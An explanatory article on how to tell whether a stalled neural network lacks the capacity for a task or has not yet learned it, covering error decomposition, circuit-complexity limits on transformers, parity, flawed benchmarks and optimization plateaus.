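# Telling capacity limits from incomplete learning when a model stops improving

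## What does it mean for a model to stall, and what can cause it?

A machine-learning model stalls when further training no longer improves its performance on a task. The model may lack the capacity to do the task, or it may have the capacity but not have learned how. The cause determines whether it is worth trying more training, a different way of training, or a different model. The cause also matters for safety, because anyone who claims that a system cannot learn a dangerous ability needs to know why the system lacks it, and a test score does not show the reason.

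The models discussed here are neural networks, which are long formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights. The architecture is the fixed form of the formula: how many successive layers of computation it has (the depth), how many numbers each layer carries (the width), and how the layers connect. Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. It requires a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and a procedure for lowering it. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a short step that way, and repeats.

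Training error is a model's error on the examples it trained on, and test error is its error on new examples of the same kind. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the more formal terms empirical risk, the average loss over a finite sample, and population risk, the average loss over the whole distribution the sample came from. A language model usually trains in stages, and it can stall at any of them. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

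On a graph of loss or accuracy against training time, a stall appears as a plateau, a stretch where the curve barely moves. Because a long plateau looks permanent, it is easy to treat this observation as a ceiling, which is the claim that performance will never exceed some level under stated conditions. It is also easy to leave out the conditions. "This model will not pass 60% with this data and this optimizer" is a different claim from "no model of this size will pass 60%", but people can cite the same plateau as evidence for either.

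### Three causes

If the plateau is real and the task is fair, the cause is either a capacity limit or incomplete learning. A capacity limit means that no setting of the weights solves the task for this architecture at this size. In incomplete learning, such a setting exists but training has not found it. This may be slow learning, in which case the current training recipe (data, objective and optimizer) would reach the solution if it ran longer. Or it may be a recipe limit, in which case the current recipe would never reach the solution but a changed one would, as happens with four-digit multiplication in small transformers.

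| Cause | Train longer | Change the recipe | Use a bigger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | Still fails | Still fails | Can succeed, if the added size supplies what was missing |
| Recipe limit | Still fails | Succeeds, with the right change | May succeed, if the larger network is easier to train |
| Slow learning | Succeeds | May succeed sooner | Often succeeds sooner |

The last column is the problem, because a bigger model can help in every row. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that, up to a point, networks with more hidden units needed fewer passes through the data to fit it. So even if a bigger model ends a stall, limited capacity may not have been the cause.

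A model can stall because of its training recipe, as well as its architecture or too little training, but people often consider only the last two. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) gives a clear example. It compares two families of networks, one of which does much worse on inputs longer than those in training. To test whether a transformer from the weaker family just needed more training, the researchers doubled the number of passes through the data and lowered the learning rate, the size of each step. The transformer's training loss stayed at 0.0030, above the 0.0023 that the better network had reached, and its error on long inputs fell only from 0.537 to 0.491, against 0.054 for the better network. The paper concludes that "the gap is architectural". In a loose sense it is, since another architecture removed it. But doubling the training is evidence only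 against slow learning, and only up to a factor of two, while changing the learning rate once tests only one new recipe. The paper also notes that the better network's structure helps optimization, which concerns what training finds and leaves open what the transformer's weights could represent.

Slow learning can also be mistaken for a property of the model. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) tests small networks as stand-ins for functions that take a lot of resources to evaluate. On thirteen problems, making the network twelve times wider made no difference after 300 training steps and little after 900, but training for longer did help. An earlier version had reported all these results at 300 steps, so the researchers had to rerun the whole benchmark. Performance improved in the rerun, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

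Occasionally the training record is enough to rule out both limited capacity and too little training. *Supervision, Not Architecture* (2026), a study of networks that match points between images, reports that one design reached an accuracy of 0.234 after five passes through the data, then declined to 0.203 by the forty-ninth. The paper cites the decline as evidence that the code was sound, since a broken component would have performed badly from the start. The same architecture had already scored 0.234, so 0.203 cannot be the limit of its capacity, and accuracy fell with longer training. The training recipe is therefore responsible for at least that small difference, but the record doesn't show whether the design could ever match its rivals.

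### How the error divides

Learning theory has a standard way of splitting up a model's error. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, extended an older two-part split to take in imperfect training. Let $E(f)$ be the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on fresh data. Write $f^*$ for the best possible predictor, $f^*_F$ for the best one in the family $F$ that the architecture can express, $f_n$ for the member of $F$ with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ for what the training run actually returned. Then, averaged over the random choice of training set,

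$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture, estimation error from having a finite sample, and optimization error from not having found the best fit to that sample. A larger family of functions lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error and computing time. More examples lower estimation error but take longer to process. Stopping the optimizer early saves time but leaves more optimization error.

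We can learn little from a model's total error alone. Suppose two models classify images, some of which are so ambiguous that even a perfect predictor would have a 2% error rate.

| Percentage points of error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 2 | 2 |
| Approximation | 15 | 1 |
| Estimation | 2 | 2 |
| Optimization | 1 | 15 |
| **Test error** | **20** | **20** |
| Training error | 16 | 16 |

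Perfect optimization would reduce Model B's test error to 5% but Model A's only to 19%. Yet the two models now have the same test error and can also have the same training error, because a network that cannot fit its training examples and one that has not yet fitted them both do badly on those examples. A large estimation error is easier to spot because it opens a gap between training and test error. Nobody can observe the values in the rows in between for a real network, because $f^*_F$ and $f_n$ are not available for comparison.

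The optimization term also combines slow learning with recipe limits. Bottou and Bousquet had reason not to separate the two. Their analysis of gradient methods assumes a convex loss, shaped roughly like a single bowl, so gradient descent gets closer to the bottom the longer it runs, and all optimization error comes from limited running time. A deep network's loss is not guaranteed to have this shape, and training can settle on a poor solution. As Jiao and colleagues describe, theoretical analyses that start from what a network can express often assume that training finds the exact minimum, which sets the optimization term to zero.

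### Representational and effective capacity

Arpit and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "capacity". Representational capacity is the set of functions that a model can express for some value of its weights. Effective capacity belongs to a learning algorithm $A$, meaning the model together with its whole training procedure, including the number of passes and the learning rate. If $A(D)$ is the set of functions that the algorithm can reach when it trains on dataset $D$, its effective capacity is the union of these sets over every possible dataset, $\bigcup_D A(D)$. Adding units or training for longer can enlarge effective capacity. A model has hit a capacity limit when the solution lies outside its representational capacity. In slow learning, the model can represent the solution but can't reach it in the current number of passes. Because effective capacity covers every possible dataset,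 it can include functions that the algorithm never learns from the data at hand.

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) quantifies this idea as the largest $n$ for which gradient descent with compute budget $t$ can memorize every possible labelling of $n$ examples, which is always below the network's theoretical capacity. For some tasks the gap is very large. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), a network with one hidden layer of only about $\log d$ units can exactly represent some functions of $d$ inputs for which, under hardness assumptions like those behind cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee predictions better than chance, even with noiseless data and a much larger network. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) makes the same distinction for transformers, between expressivity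 (whether some transformer solves the task) and learnability (whether training on finite data will find it).

Researchers measuring capacity can easily confuse the two meanings. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, revisited earlier estimates of how many facts a transformer can store. One earlier team had concluded that memorizing Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. That team trained for 50 to 200 passes over the data, though its own analysis put saturation near 1,000 passes. Basareh and colleagues searched systematically for good training settings and allowed up to 40,000 passes. In their tests, on up to 49,920 random facts, the width needed to memorize all the facts grew only logarithmically with their number. At least part of the architecture's apparent storage limit had come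 from short training and light tuning. Their minimum widths are still only the smallest at which training succeeded, and a narrower network might memorize the same facts with training settings that nobody has tried.

### Stalls that come from somewhere else

Sometimes a model stalls because its training data lack the information it needs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network fitted its training pictures perfectly both times, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, which is chance. The model, its size and the optimizer were unchanged, so the labels alone caused the failure. Seeing each fact too few times can also limit what a model learns.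 Basareh and colleagues cite a study in which transformers stored 2 bits of information per parameter when training showed them each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it showed them each fact 100 times. A lack of data counts as a recipe limit under the definition above, because data are part of the recipe, but adjusting the optimizer will not fix it.

The test may be at fault instead. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach its empirical ceiling, meaning the best score observed so far. They found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated, and the cause could be the models, noise in the scoring or flaws in the questions. Because the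 ceiling is only the best score so far, it doesn't predict what later models will reach.

Mislabelled answers can produce a convincing plateau. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems graded automatically by hidden tests, the best score rose from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Of these, 59.4% had material flaws. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The audit therefore found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would have scored roughly 84%, not far above the 80.9% already reached. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation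 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken and warns that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases.

Finally, weak elicitation can make a model appear to have stalled when it can do the task, because the prompt, tools or computing time allowed don't bring the ability out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that success on hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens (fragments of text) a model could use per attempt doubled, so a score at one fixed budget is a single point on a rising curve. In later tests that also covered software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, AISI found that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially with newer models.

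### What one success proves

If one set of weights solves a task, the architecture can represent a solution, whether those weights came from ordinary training, a recipe that nobody would use in practice, or a researcher who set them by hand. A failed training run does not prove a capacity limit, because a capacity limit means that no setting of the weights works, and a run tries very few of them. The failure is evidence about the recipe used. Twenty failures under very different recipes therefore make a capacity limit more plausible than twenty under nearly the same one, but they still do not prove it.

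A success is evidence of capacity only if it is genuine and on the task in question. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, but in one of them its written reasoning used a detail that was missing from the problem description and that it remembered from release notes. That solution shows that the model could recall the detail, but it is little evidence of programming ability. A larger model's success also doesn't prove anything about its smaller predecessor.

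Whether a tester sees a model succeed also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos model solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model, including the earlier Mythos version, had solved it before. At that success rate, a tester who stopped after three attempts would see only failures about a third of the time. Inability arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, have to start from failures like these unless there is a mathematical proof that no setting of the weights would let the model do it.

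## What can theory prove that an architecture cannot do?

A proof of a capacity limit has to cover every possible setting of the weights. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, face a larger version of this difficulty with P ≠ NP, a central conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no efficient method for finding them. Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a proof would have to show that every set of weights, and every other efficient algorithm, fails on one of these problems, and he sees no good way to do this. Proofs about transformers are more manageable because transformers are a much weaker kind of machine.

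### How one proof can cover every set of weights

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and then a small network called the feed-forward block processes each position separately. Both operations handle all positions in parallel. The model produces each output token by running through its layers once, which is called a forward pass, and the number of layers is the same for ten input tokens or ten thousand. A longer input therefore allows more parallel computation in a forward pass but no more sequential steps.

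Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates acting on bits, have the same restriction if their depth is fixed. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length $n$ grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of $n$. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough.

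Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer that stores each number in at most $c \log n$ bits, for some constant $c$. Their proof replaces the transformer with circuits one layer at a time. A number with $c \log_2 n$ bits can take only $n^c$ values, so a circuit of acceptable size can hold a complete table of what a function does to it. Attention also has to add up $n$ numbers, which threshold gates can do in some constant depth $d_\oplus$. A transformer with $d$ layers then becomes a circuit of depth

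$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

The weights do not appear in this formula because they affect what the gates compute, not how deep the circuit is. The same argument therefore covers every choice of weights. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal tightened the limit to families of circuits that a single simple procedure can generate for every input length, which excludes families that use unrelated designs for different lengths. If a task lies outside this class, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve it at every input length in one forward pass.

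### What the limits depend on

Showing that a task lies outside TC0 is hard. A standard example is to follow five objects through a long series of shuffles and report their final order. This task is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to $\log n$. Fixed-depth transformers therefore cannot solve it if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Theorists generally expect that they are, but nobody has proved it. Even for threshold circuits of depth two, the known lower bounds on size are small powers of $n$. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of one concept depends on others through a deep tree of prerequisites. Because TC0 and NC1 have not been proved different, it leaves open whether tracing mastery through such a tree lies outside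 TC0.

AI systems have recently settled some famous questions in this area, but not whether TC0 equals NC1. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the most important complexity result of the year, but says that it gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from this hypothesis, and those results have now lost their premise (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The same could happen to limits on transformers that assume TC0 ≠ NC1.

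The limits also depend on how the proof models the transformer. London and Kanade showed in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) that with constant precision and rounding after every arithmetic operation, transformers fall within AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. AC0 does not contain majority, the task of deciding whether at least half the bits are ones. With logarithmic precision and enough pause tokens, which are filler tokens that carry no information, transformers can compute everything in TC0. The construction gives each gate of the circuit its own positions in the sequence. Altabaa and colleagues note that if the width may grow with the input, a transformer can gather the whole input at one position and compute the answer in the feed-forward block, so limits based on depth no longer apply.

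### Parity

Changing the type of attention can reverse a result about what an architecture can do. This happens with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Parity is demanding because flipping any single bit changes the answer.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, describe how the theory developed. In 2020 Hahn proved that no transformer of fixed depth can compute parity if it uses hard attention, where each attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) reads from exactly one position. Two years later Hao and colleagues placed these models inside AC0, a circuit class known since the 1980s not to contain parity. These proofs do not apply to real transformers, although they seemed to explain why those did badly on parity in practice. Real transformers use soft attention,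 which takes a weighted average over many positions and can therefore count. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity, which showed that the capacity limit came from the simplified hard-attention model.

That construction was also unrealistic because its signal for each position depended on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed this dependence in 2025 with a three-layer construction. However, it required every position to attend to all the others, which language models don't allow, and it set no limit on how large the position signals could grow. Another two-layer construction from 2025 needed hard attention and a form of normalization that ordinary training cannot use.

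The 2026 paper avoids all of these assumptions with a four-layer construction. The first layer splits the input into a fixed number of strings, each containing relatively few ones. For each string, the next two layers use weighted averages to encode the number of ones, $\Sigma$, and the last layer computes attention scores that peak sharply at position $\Sigma$. Each position $i$ carries the value $(-1)^i$, so the value at the peak shows whether $\Sigma$ is even or odd. With six ones, attention peaks at position six, where the value is +1, which means even. The final feed-forward block combines the results for the separate strings. The position signals include the term $i^{10}$, which is about $10^{24}$ at position 256. The construction proves that the architecture can represent parity, but it is hard to imagine training arriving at such a solution.

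Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved, without relying on any conjecture, that one layer is not enough to compute parity. The output of an attention head at the last position is a ratio of two sums. Each input bit only switches one term of each sum between two fixed values, so both sums are linear in the input bits. The feed-forward block then adds a fixed number of simple operations, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. The weights affect only the coefficients of these polynomials. Kane proved that, averaged over inputs and ignoring logarithmic factors, at most about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ possible single-bit flips change the answer of any such function. For parity, all $n$ flips change the answer, so the minimum number of layers is two.

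### All lengths or one length

The one-layer result is about a transformer of fixed width and every input length. At any one length, a single layer can compute parity if it is wide enough. If attention weights all positions equally, the last position receives the fraction of ones, which gives their number $s$. Writing $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for $\max(0,z)$, a standard building block of feed-forward networks, we have

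$$s \bmod 2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \cdots \pm 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-n+1).$$

For $s=3$ this is $3-4+2=1$. The formula has $n$ terms, so eight units are enough for strings of eight bits. One layer of any given width fails at some length, but the theorem does not give that length.

A model can get around the limit on the shuffling task in a similar way. It can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the shuffles in order. A million shuffles need only 20 rounds. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a model of fixed depth must fail on long enough sequences, but one with enough layers for 20 rounds might handle any input its users could supply.

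The same gap appears when transformers are trained on majority. Real hardware has fixed precision, so London and Kanade's result implies that no real transformer computes majority at all lengths. But Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 32 bits, using mostly 16-bit arithmetic, and some then solved majority on strings of up to 256 bits.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is an extreme case, because it overturned a claim about all input lengths with an algorithm that makes no difference at any length we could use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility only for inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

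### Chain of thought

The limits so far apply to one forward pass. When a language model writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before its answer, it makes a new pass for every token and reads what it has already written. The number of steps it can take in sequence then depends on how much it writes as well as how many layers it has. To compute parity, it could go through the string and, after each bit, write the parity of the bits so far. Each new token would depend only on the previous token and the next bit, so computing it would take very little depth.

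Pause tokens do not have this effect because their content is fixed in advance. They give the model more positions to compute with in parallel, but do not let it build on an earlier result in a later pass. A transformer with polynomially many pause tokens can still only solve problems in TC0, whereas one that writes its own intermediate tokens can simulate any computation if it can write enough of them.

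That last condition means other limits may still apply. Altabaa and colleagues cite proofs that certain problems need a minimum number of written steps, and a deployed model has a finite budget for those steps. But a proof about one forward pass shows only that the model cannot answer immediately. A proof that a deployed model cannot do a task has to account for all the tokens the model may write and any tools it may call.

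### How well the theories predict what training achieves

In October 2026, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared seven theories of transformers with the behaviour of trained models. For each of 19 tasks, they determined whether it is easy or hard under each theory, proving new results where the literature had none. The tasks include majority, parity, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths through graphs.

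They then ran three sets of experiments. In the first, they trained transformers with four layers and a width of 256, each on one task at one input size from 8 to 256. They used between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices). They counted a task as easy if at least one run at size 256 scored 90%, on a scale where, for most tasks, chance is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%. In the second, they trained models on inputs up to size 32 and tested them up to size 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. The table shows the number of tasks on which each theory's prediction matched the outcome.

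| Theory | What it models | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier positions | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without threshold gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits with threshold gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions meeting a condition | 16 | 13 | 12 |
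| MPC | Many machines exchanging messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later input | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | How often flipping one bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

In the first set of experiments, "hard" predictions were much more reliable than "easy" ones. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Part of the difference is that failure was more common than success. Eleven of the 19 tasks turned out hard, so guessing "hard" every time would have scored 11, one more than TC0 or MPC. The rest of the difference comes from what "easy" means. For some theories, it means that somebody has constructed a solution by hand, which training may not find, while for TC0 it means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

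The 34 correct "hard" predictions are also weaker evidence of capacity limits than they seem. Only two of the seven theories, TC0 and MPC, set an upper limit on what transformers with soft attention can express. They class only two of the tasks as hard, both about finding paths through graphs, and both predictions rest on unproved conjectures. The other five theories describe hard attention or a subset of what soft attention can do, have no proven relation to transformers, or concern learning. This also explains the six mistakes, which were all about majority, looking up a symbol by position, or finding what followed the last occurrence of a symbol. Each came from a theory whose version of attention cannot average over the input or cannot look things up by content.

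Four of the theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but three of them attributed the difficulty to a limit on what transformers can express, which was not why the models failed. With strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, the five runs reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on the training examples, where guessing gives 50%. Only 256 such strings exist, and the researchers drew each bit independently with equal chances of 0 and 1, so each string appeared about 256 times in the training set. Over eight passes, the model saw each one about 2,000 times. Memorizing 256 answers would have been enough to answer every example correctly. The network also had ample capacity, since each of its feed-forward blocks has 1,024 units and the formula above needs eight. (The blocks use a smoother function than ReLU, but it can approximate ReLU closely.) The failure was therefore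 incomplete learning, though it is less clear whether the cause was slow learning or a recipe limit, because every run stopped after 2,048 steps. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the cause, because it concerns what training can find.

The Edge Existence task is to check whether a particular connection appears in a list of a graph's connections. Four theories class it as easy, but small transformers failed to learn it when only the final answer carried a label. The researchers then labelled every connection according to whether it matched the query, and moved the query to the start of the input so that the model could compare each connection with it while reading. With both changes, training succeeded at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%, just short of the threshold. Because the input order also changed, this success doesn't quite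 prove that the transformers can do the original task, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the labels. But it makes a capacity limit an unlikely explanation for the original failure.

The bracket-matching results also show how much a failed search can miss. With one type of bracket and no limit on nesting, the four-layer model of width 256 solved the task only up to size 64. In the experiments on longer inputs, a model with the same depth but half the width solved it up to size 256. That model used no position encoding and succeeded with only one of five seeds, in only one of the 27 combinations.

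The language models failed on some tasks that the small transformers had learned. Without reasoning, they succeeded robustly only on Edge Existence and on checking whether every bit is a one. They failed on majority and on looking up a symbol by position as inputs grew. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain these failures, because the models are much larger than four layers. When GPT-5 was allowed to reason before answering the same prompts, it solved most tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one version of the lookup task, and some of the addition failures occurred because responses ran out of tokens.

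### What a theorem adds to a diagnosis

The most useful theorem would give the point at which a particular model must fail. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, claims that a transformer's layer count and width set a number of reasoning steps beyond which accuracy collapses, whatever the training. The measured limits range from 19 to 31 steps across twelve architectures. The evidence is weaker than the claim. Fine-tuning on solutions of the best possible length recovered less than four percentage points. The thesis takes this to rule out the main alternative explanation, but it shows only that one kind of training recipe failed. The thesis also proves a limit on circuits that count modulo a prime number, but that limit does not carry over to transformers, because transformers with soft attention can compute majority and those circuits cannot.

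In practice, theory is better at ruling out a capacity limit than at establishing one. To rule one out, a construction only has to fit the actual architecture, precision and input length. An impossibility proof has to fit all of these too, and must also cover any reasoning the model may write out. A proof that does so is a good reason to stop adjusting the training and add layers or intermediate steps instead. If the proof only rules out solving the task at every length, or assumes a different kind of attention, then a failure at one length is little evidence that the proven limit was the cause. For parity, accuracy on the training examples was better evidence of the cause than the theorems that had predicted the failure.

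## Why would training miss a solution that the model could represent?

Small transformers failed to learn the parity of eight bits although they had ample capacity for it. Such failures can happen because gradient descent starts from random weights and follows only the slope of the loss at its current position. A solution elsewhere doesn't affect training unless the slope leads towards it. How long a plateau lasts depends on why the slope doesn't lead to the solution, or leads to it only slowly.

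### Sharp, isolated solutions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty of parity to how strongly its answer depends on individual bits. Let $s(x,f)$ be the number of single-bit flips of the string $x$ that change the answer of a yes-or-no function $f$. The average sensitivity of $f$ is the mean of this number over all strings of length $n$:

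$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(x,f).$$

For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. For majority, only nearly balanced strings matter. If $n = 2m+1$, a string with $m$ or $m+1$ ones has $m+1$ flips that change the answer, and every other string has none. The average is therefore

$$as_n(\text{majority}) = \frac{2(m+1)}{2^n}\binom{n}{m} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

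With 101 bits, this is about 8, against 101 for parity.

High sensitivity is difficult for a transformer because attention takes averages, and changing one bit out of $n$ typically moves an average by only about $1/n$. To reverse the answer, the network has to amplify that small shift. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position to a fixed spread. If those numbers are almost equal, rescaling divides them by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies their differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that the amplification from both sources together must grow at least as fast as $as_n(f)/\sqrt{n \log n}$. This bound grows with $n$ for parity but shrinks for majority.

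Amplification of this kind depends on numbers that almost cancel, and a small random change to the weights upsets the cancellation. Hahn and Rofin measured this effect as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after such a change to the weights. They proved that, with outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, a wide enough network and very long strings, sharpness is at least about $as_n(f)/n$, however small the change. For parity this bound is 1, the mean squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string, so even a tiny change to the weights ruins the solution. For majority the bound is 0, so the theorem does not imply the same problem.

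High curvature in the loss around a solution can permanently keep training from reaching it. Suppose the loss near a solution is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the solution and $h$ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, so the weights move further away whenever $h > 2/\eta$. The theorem implies that the curvature at a parity solution grows without limit as strings get longer. At some length, plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate can no longer settle there, however long it runs. This is a limit of the training recipe, and a smaller learning rate might remove it but slow training. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens or a training time for shorter strings. As Hahn and Rofin acknowledge, it describes the loss surface in the limit of long inputs, not the path that training takes.

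Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers that learned parity on strings of up to 30 bits. Sharpness rose with length about 28 times as fast for parity as for majority. At 25 bits, averaged over 39 successful runs, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. By default, each run lasted 10,000 steps with 1,024 examples per step, about 20 times as many examples as Altabaa and colleagues used in the runs that failed on eight bits. The two studies also used different architectures. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so we can't tell how often training succeeded. Still, their result makes slow learning a plausible explanation for the failure at eight bits.

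In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a result about transformers with random weights, as at the start of training. Such a transformer, with width $D$ and $L$ layers, almost surely has at least $n^{(D-1)/2L-5}$ strings on which no single flip changes the answer, once $n$ is large enough. Parity has no such strings, so random weights almost surely do not compute it. The same is true of the function that returns the first bit, yet they found that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths.

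The paper calls both functions "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but the theorem doesn't show this, because training moves the weights away from their random start. In ordinary linear regression, the best weights are also a single point that a random guess would never hit, and gradient descent finds it easily. The guarantee also applies only to long inputs. For a width of 128 and two layers, the size of Hahn and Rofin's models, the formula gives more strings than exist at every length from 2 to 205 bits, so the guarantee cannot begin before 206 bits and does not explain a failure at eight bits.

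Having the model write out the parity so far after each bit removes the sharpness, because each step's sensitivity does not grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even at around 300 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper bound on the error for parity. The bound grows linearly with length when the model writes such steps and exponentially when it doesn't. It assumes an idealized learner that prefers flat solutions with small weights, and a large upper bound does not prove that the error is large. The measurements on trained models are better evidence that changing the recipe helps.

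### A signal too weak to follow

In sparse parity, the answer is the parity of $k$ of the $n$ bits, and the learner does not know which ones. The function's average sensitivity is $k$, which stays fixed as $n$ grows, so Hahn and Rofin's argument does not apply. The difficulty is finding the relevant bits. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three and 2,118,760 possible sets of five. A learner that tests one set at a time cannot tell when it is close, because the parity of any wrong set agrees with the correct answer exactly half the time, even if the set contains all but one of the relevant bits.

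The examples contain enough information. Each one rules out about half of the remaining sets, so around 21 examples would nearly identify the right set of five. If no labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, can find the set quickly. The problem is harder for gradient descent because it uses average slopes, which depend only weakly on which bits are relevant. When the slopes are noisy, the number of computational steps it needs grows at least as fast as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, whatever the architecture.

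Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary networks came close to this limit on small problems. They trained many kinds of network, including a simplified transformer, on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant. Each kind of network had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps, although the transformer needed larger batches. Most training curves were flat for a long time and then fell abruptly.

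Barak and colleagues concluded that training strengthens the relevant weights throughout the plateau, although the loss does not show it. If training were instead a random search, it would be as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have finished almost immediately. None of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

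They could follow this process exactly in an idealized network. It divides the bits into $k$ groups, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. Suppose all the weights start at 1. If training follows the exact average slope in very small steps, the irrelevant weights do not change, and each relevant weight $w$ obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}.$$

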